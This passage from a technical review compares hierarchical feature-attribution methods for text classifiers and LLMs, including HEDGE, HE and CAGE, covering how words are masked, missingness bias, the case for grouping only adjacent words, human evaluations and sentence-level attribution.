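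The same hierarchy and classifier can produce different test results depending on how the tester chooses which words to mask. In this example, masking 20% of the text means masking two words. Ju and colleagues go through the groups from the highest score down and skip any that are too large, so they mask "superb" and "brilliant", and the output falls by 2. Chen and colleagues rank only the single words at the bottom of the tree, so they mask "decent" and "lift", and the output falls by 0.8.

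When only one word can be masked, HE with leave-one-out always masks the same word as plain leave-one-out, because no group fits. This matters for short texts, and even the longer SST-2 sentences that Edin and colleagues used had a median length of 19 words, so masking 10% means masking one or two words. On SST-2, HE's lead over leave-one-out at 10% was 9.1 percentage points with padding, all of which must come from sentences where at least two words could be masked.

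*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) avoids the conversion by masking each explanation as a unit. The explanations are single tokens, pairs of tokens or pairs of spans, and the evaluation masks one more at a time up to a limit calculated for each text. This method would suit groups with gaps, but masking a pair of long spans removes far more text than masking a pair of tokens, so the fairness of the comparison depends on how the limits are set.

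### Reactions to the masking itself

A model may also change its prediction because masked text looks strange, not because evidence is missing. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) measured this distortion, known as missingness bias, by comparing how often a model chose each label on complete and masked inputs. In one of their examples, an image classifier stopped recognising a visible brain tumour after they masked irrelevant parts of the scan.

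They also tested a Llama model with eight billion parameters on medical questions, masking words by replacing them with a filler string. The bias varied with the share of the input masked. A linear correction of the model's outputs reduced the bias, and fitting a separate correction for each masking rate reduced it more. Their evidence that the correction also improves explanations comes from brain scans, so it is less certain that the correction would improve explanations for text.

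This variation is a problem for hierarchies because scoring different groups requires different amounts of masking. In a 20-word text, HEDGE masks 19 words to score a single word and ten to score a ten-word span. Some of the change in scores between levels of the tree could therefore come from the number of padding tokens. HE with leave-one-out masks only the group itself, so the bias should matter least for the small groups that AOPC tests.

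Recent papers hide words in other ways. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the token in the text but prevents every position from attending to it. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) includes "soft" tests that randomly remove part of each token's embedding, in a proportion that depends on the token's attribution score. Soft tests need a score for every token, so a tester would again have to divide group scores among words. Ju and colleagues used only padding and deletion, so it is unclear whether unrestricted merging would keep its lead under these alternatives.

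### Why the cohesion score doesn't settle the matter

HEDGE's cohesion score is the fall in probability after the words of the top-scoring span are scattered. It seems more relevant because it tests a group instead of single words, but it suits only groups of adjacent words. The words in "Nobody … bored" are already apart, so scattering them doesn't test whether they belong together.

Even for spans, the score measures sensitivity to word order rather than interaction. Suppose a classifier outputs 3 whenever "not" and "bad" are both present, in any order, and 0 otherwise. The interaction between the words is 3, but scattering them leaves the output unchanged, so the cohesion score is 0. Scattering can also create new phrases. If "not" lands before "good" elsewhere in the review, the probability may fall because of the new phrase rather than the loss of the old one.

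A fairer test would measure how well each tree's groups predict the classifier's output on masked versions of the text that weren't used to build the tree. Mahé and SPEX evaluate their groups by prediction error or a similar measure, which applies equally to groups with and without gaps. The result would still depend on how the tester masks words and chooses the versions.

### The case for adjacency

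The most familiar argument for the connecting rule is that people read continuous phrases more easily than scattered words. Ju and colleagues accept this, and HE's late groups, which add words like "of" and "from" one at a time, support it. But a short group with a gap can be easier to read than a long span. In "Nobody in the audience was bored", the group "Nobody … bored" has two words, but the shortest span containing both is the whole six-word sentence. That span would have been too long for Chen and colleagues, who had to limit the features they showed to people to five words because the top spans could be very long and hard to use. Readability also concerns how useful an explanation is to people, and a readable tree may still leave out what the classifier did.

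Adjacency also saves computation. With leave-one-out, HE runs the model about a fifth as many times on a 20-word text if it groups only adjacent words. The saving hardly matters for one sentence but is a serious advantage for long reviews. The alternative to requiring adjacency is to sample combinations, as ProxySPEX does, instead of checking every pair.

Fewer candidates should also mean fewer groups formed by chance. Suppose each pair of non-interacting words has an independent 1% chance of looking like a strong interaction because of estimation error. The chance of at least one false alarm is 17% among the 19 adjacent pairs in a 20-word sentence, and 85% among all 190 pairs. This matters for HE with LIME, which relies on random samples. Leave-one-out has no sampling error, although odd outputs on masked text could have a similar effect.

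Joining only adjacent groups reduces false alarms, but it also ignores genuine interactions between separated words. A program could instead check a distant pair in a second context before joining it, as Archipelago does for every pair, or require stronger evidence as the distance grows. Interactions in GPT-2 and BERT weakened only modestly over six positions, which supports penalizing distance more than it supports banning distant pairs. The adjacency rule also doesn't eliminate chance groups, because a program that builds a complete tree must keep joining groups even when none of them interact.

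A more technical argument for adjacency is that scattered words shown alone are unlike anything in the model's training data, so the model's output for them may be meaningless. This applies to Archipelago, which scores each group by masking everything else, but it also applies to HEDGE's adjacent spans, since "waste of good" surrounded by padding isn't ordinary text either. The argument is weaker for HE with leave-one-out, which masks only the group and so leaves most of the sentence intact when the group is small. It still has some force there, because removing two separated words breaks the sentence in two places instead of one. The argument depends on how the model handles the altered text. Whether that text looks like nonsense to a person is irrelevant, as Edin and colleagues note.

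### What people have judged

The human evidence favours span methods mainly because their developers collected more of it. ACD's student survey and the trust rankings for SOC and SCD both involved trees of spans. For HEDGE, nine online workers guessed a model's prediction from short features. The sample question showed the review "Not a bad movie at all!" and gave "positive", "negative" and "N/A" as possible answers for each of the features "bad movie" and "not a bad". The same form could include "not … bad", so it would be easy to compare features with and without gaps directly.

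None of these studies made that comparison. Ju and colleagues ran no human study of HE, apparently because they couldn't afford one large enough to be reliable. The workers who judged Mahé usually preferred its groups, which can have gaps, to LIME's list of single words, but they weren't shown a tree of spans.

In the HEDGE experiments, people guessed BERT's predictions less accurately than the LSTM's or the CNN's, although BERT was the most accurate classifier. Chen and colleagues suggest a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Another possible explanation is that BERT relied more on combinations that didn't fit into five consecutive words.

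Even a well-designed study of this kind wouldn't establish faithfulness. In *Logic Traps*, Ju and colleagues trained a BERT model on RACE, a reading test in which the model chooses an answer using a passage and a question. The model was 65.7% accurate, and when they replaced the questions with empty text, it still gave its original answer 64.0% of the time. A person would expect an explanation to connect the question with the passage, but for many of these answers the model didn't need the question. This also weakens the argument that a task requiring joint reasoning forces a model to combine distant words.

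### Sentences as units in large language models

Prompts for large language models can be far longer than film reviews, and many attribution methods for these models score whole sentences. A sentence is a span, so these methods keep words in familiar units but can still credit several sentences from different parts of the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) takes this approach with a method called CAGE, which traces how prompt sentences influence an answer, both directly and through sentences the model generated earlier.

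For methods that score tokens, CAGE averages the scores over all links from the tokens in one sentence to the tokens in another. For methods based on masking, it can mask a whole sentence at once instead. Grouping words into sentences leaves far fewer pairs to consider and fewer scores to read. A prompt with ten sentences of twenty words has 19,900 pairs of words but only 45 pairs of sentences, and a reader can take in ten scores more easily than 200.

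Averaging token scores can hide a decisive word. If one token in a 20-token sentence scores 2 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.1. A four-token sentence with one token scoring 1 and the rest 0 averages 0.25 and ranks higher. Positive and negative scores in the same sentence can also cancel out. Masking the whole sentence avoids the averaging, but it doesn't show which words mattered or how they combined.

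CAGE loses more information when it builds its graph. It sets negative influences to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. Walker and Ewetz acknowledge that negative influences can be informative, but found that passing them through the graph made the totals unstable. CAGE then adds up the influence along every path. If an answer depends on two prompt sentences, both can receive credit, but the scores don't show whether the model needed both or either would have been enough.

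One test question asks for the number of letters between the first and last letters of a film director's first name. One sentence names the director, Martha Coolidge, and another connects the film to an actress mentioned in the question. A sentence-level explanation can pick out both sentences despite the text between them, but it can't single out the word "Martha". In the main experiments, CAGE did better than simpler ways of combining the same base scores in every comparison of faithfulness. But those tests deleted whole sentences for all methods, so they don't show whether a sentence is the right unit.
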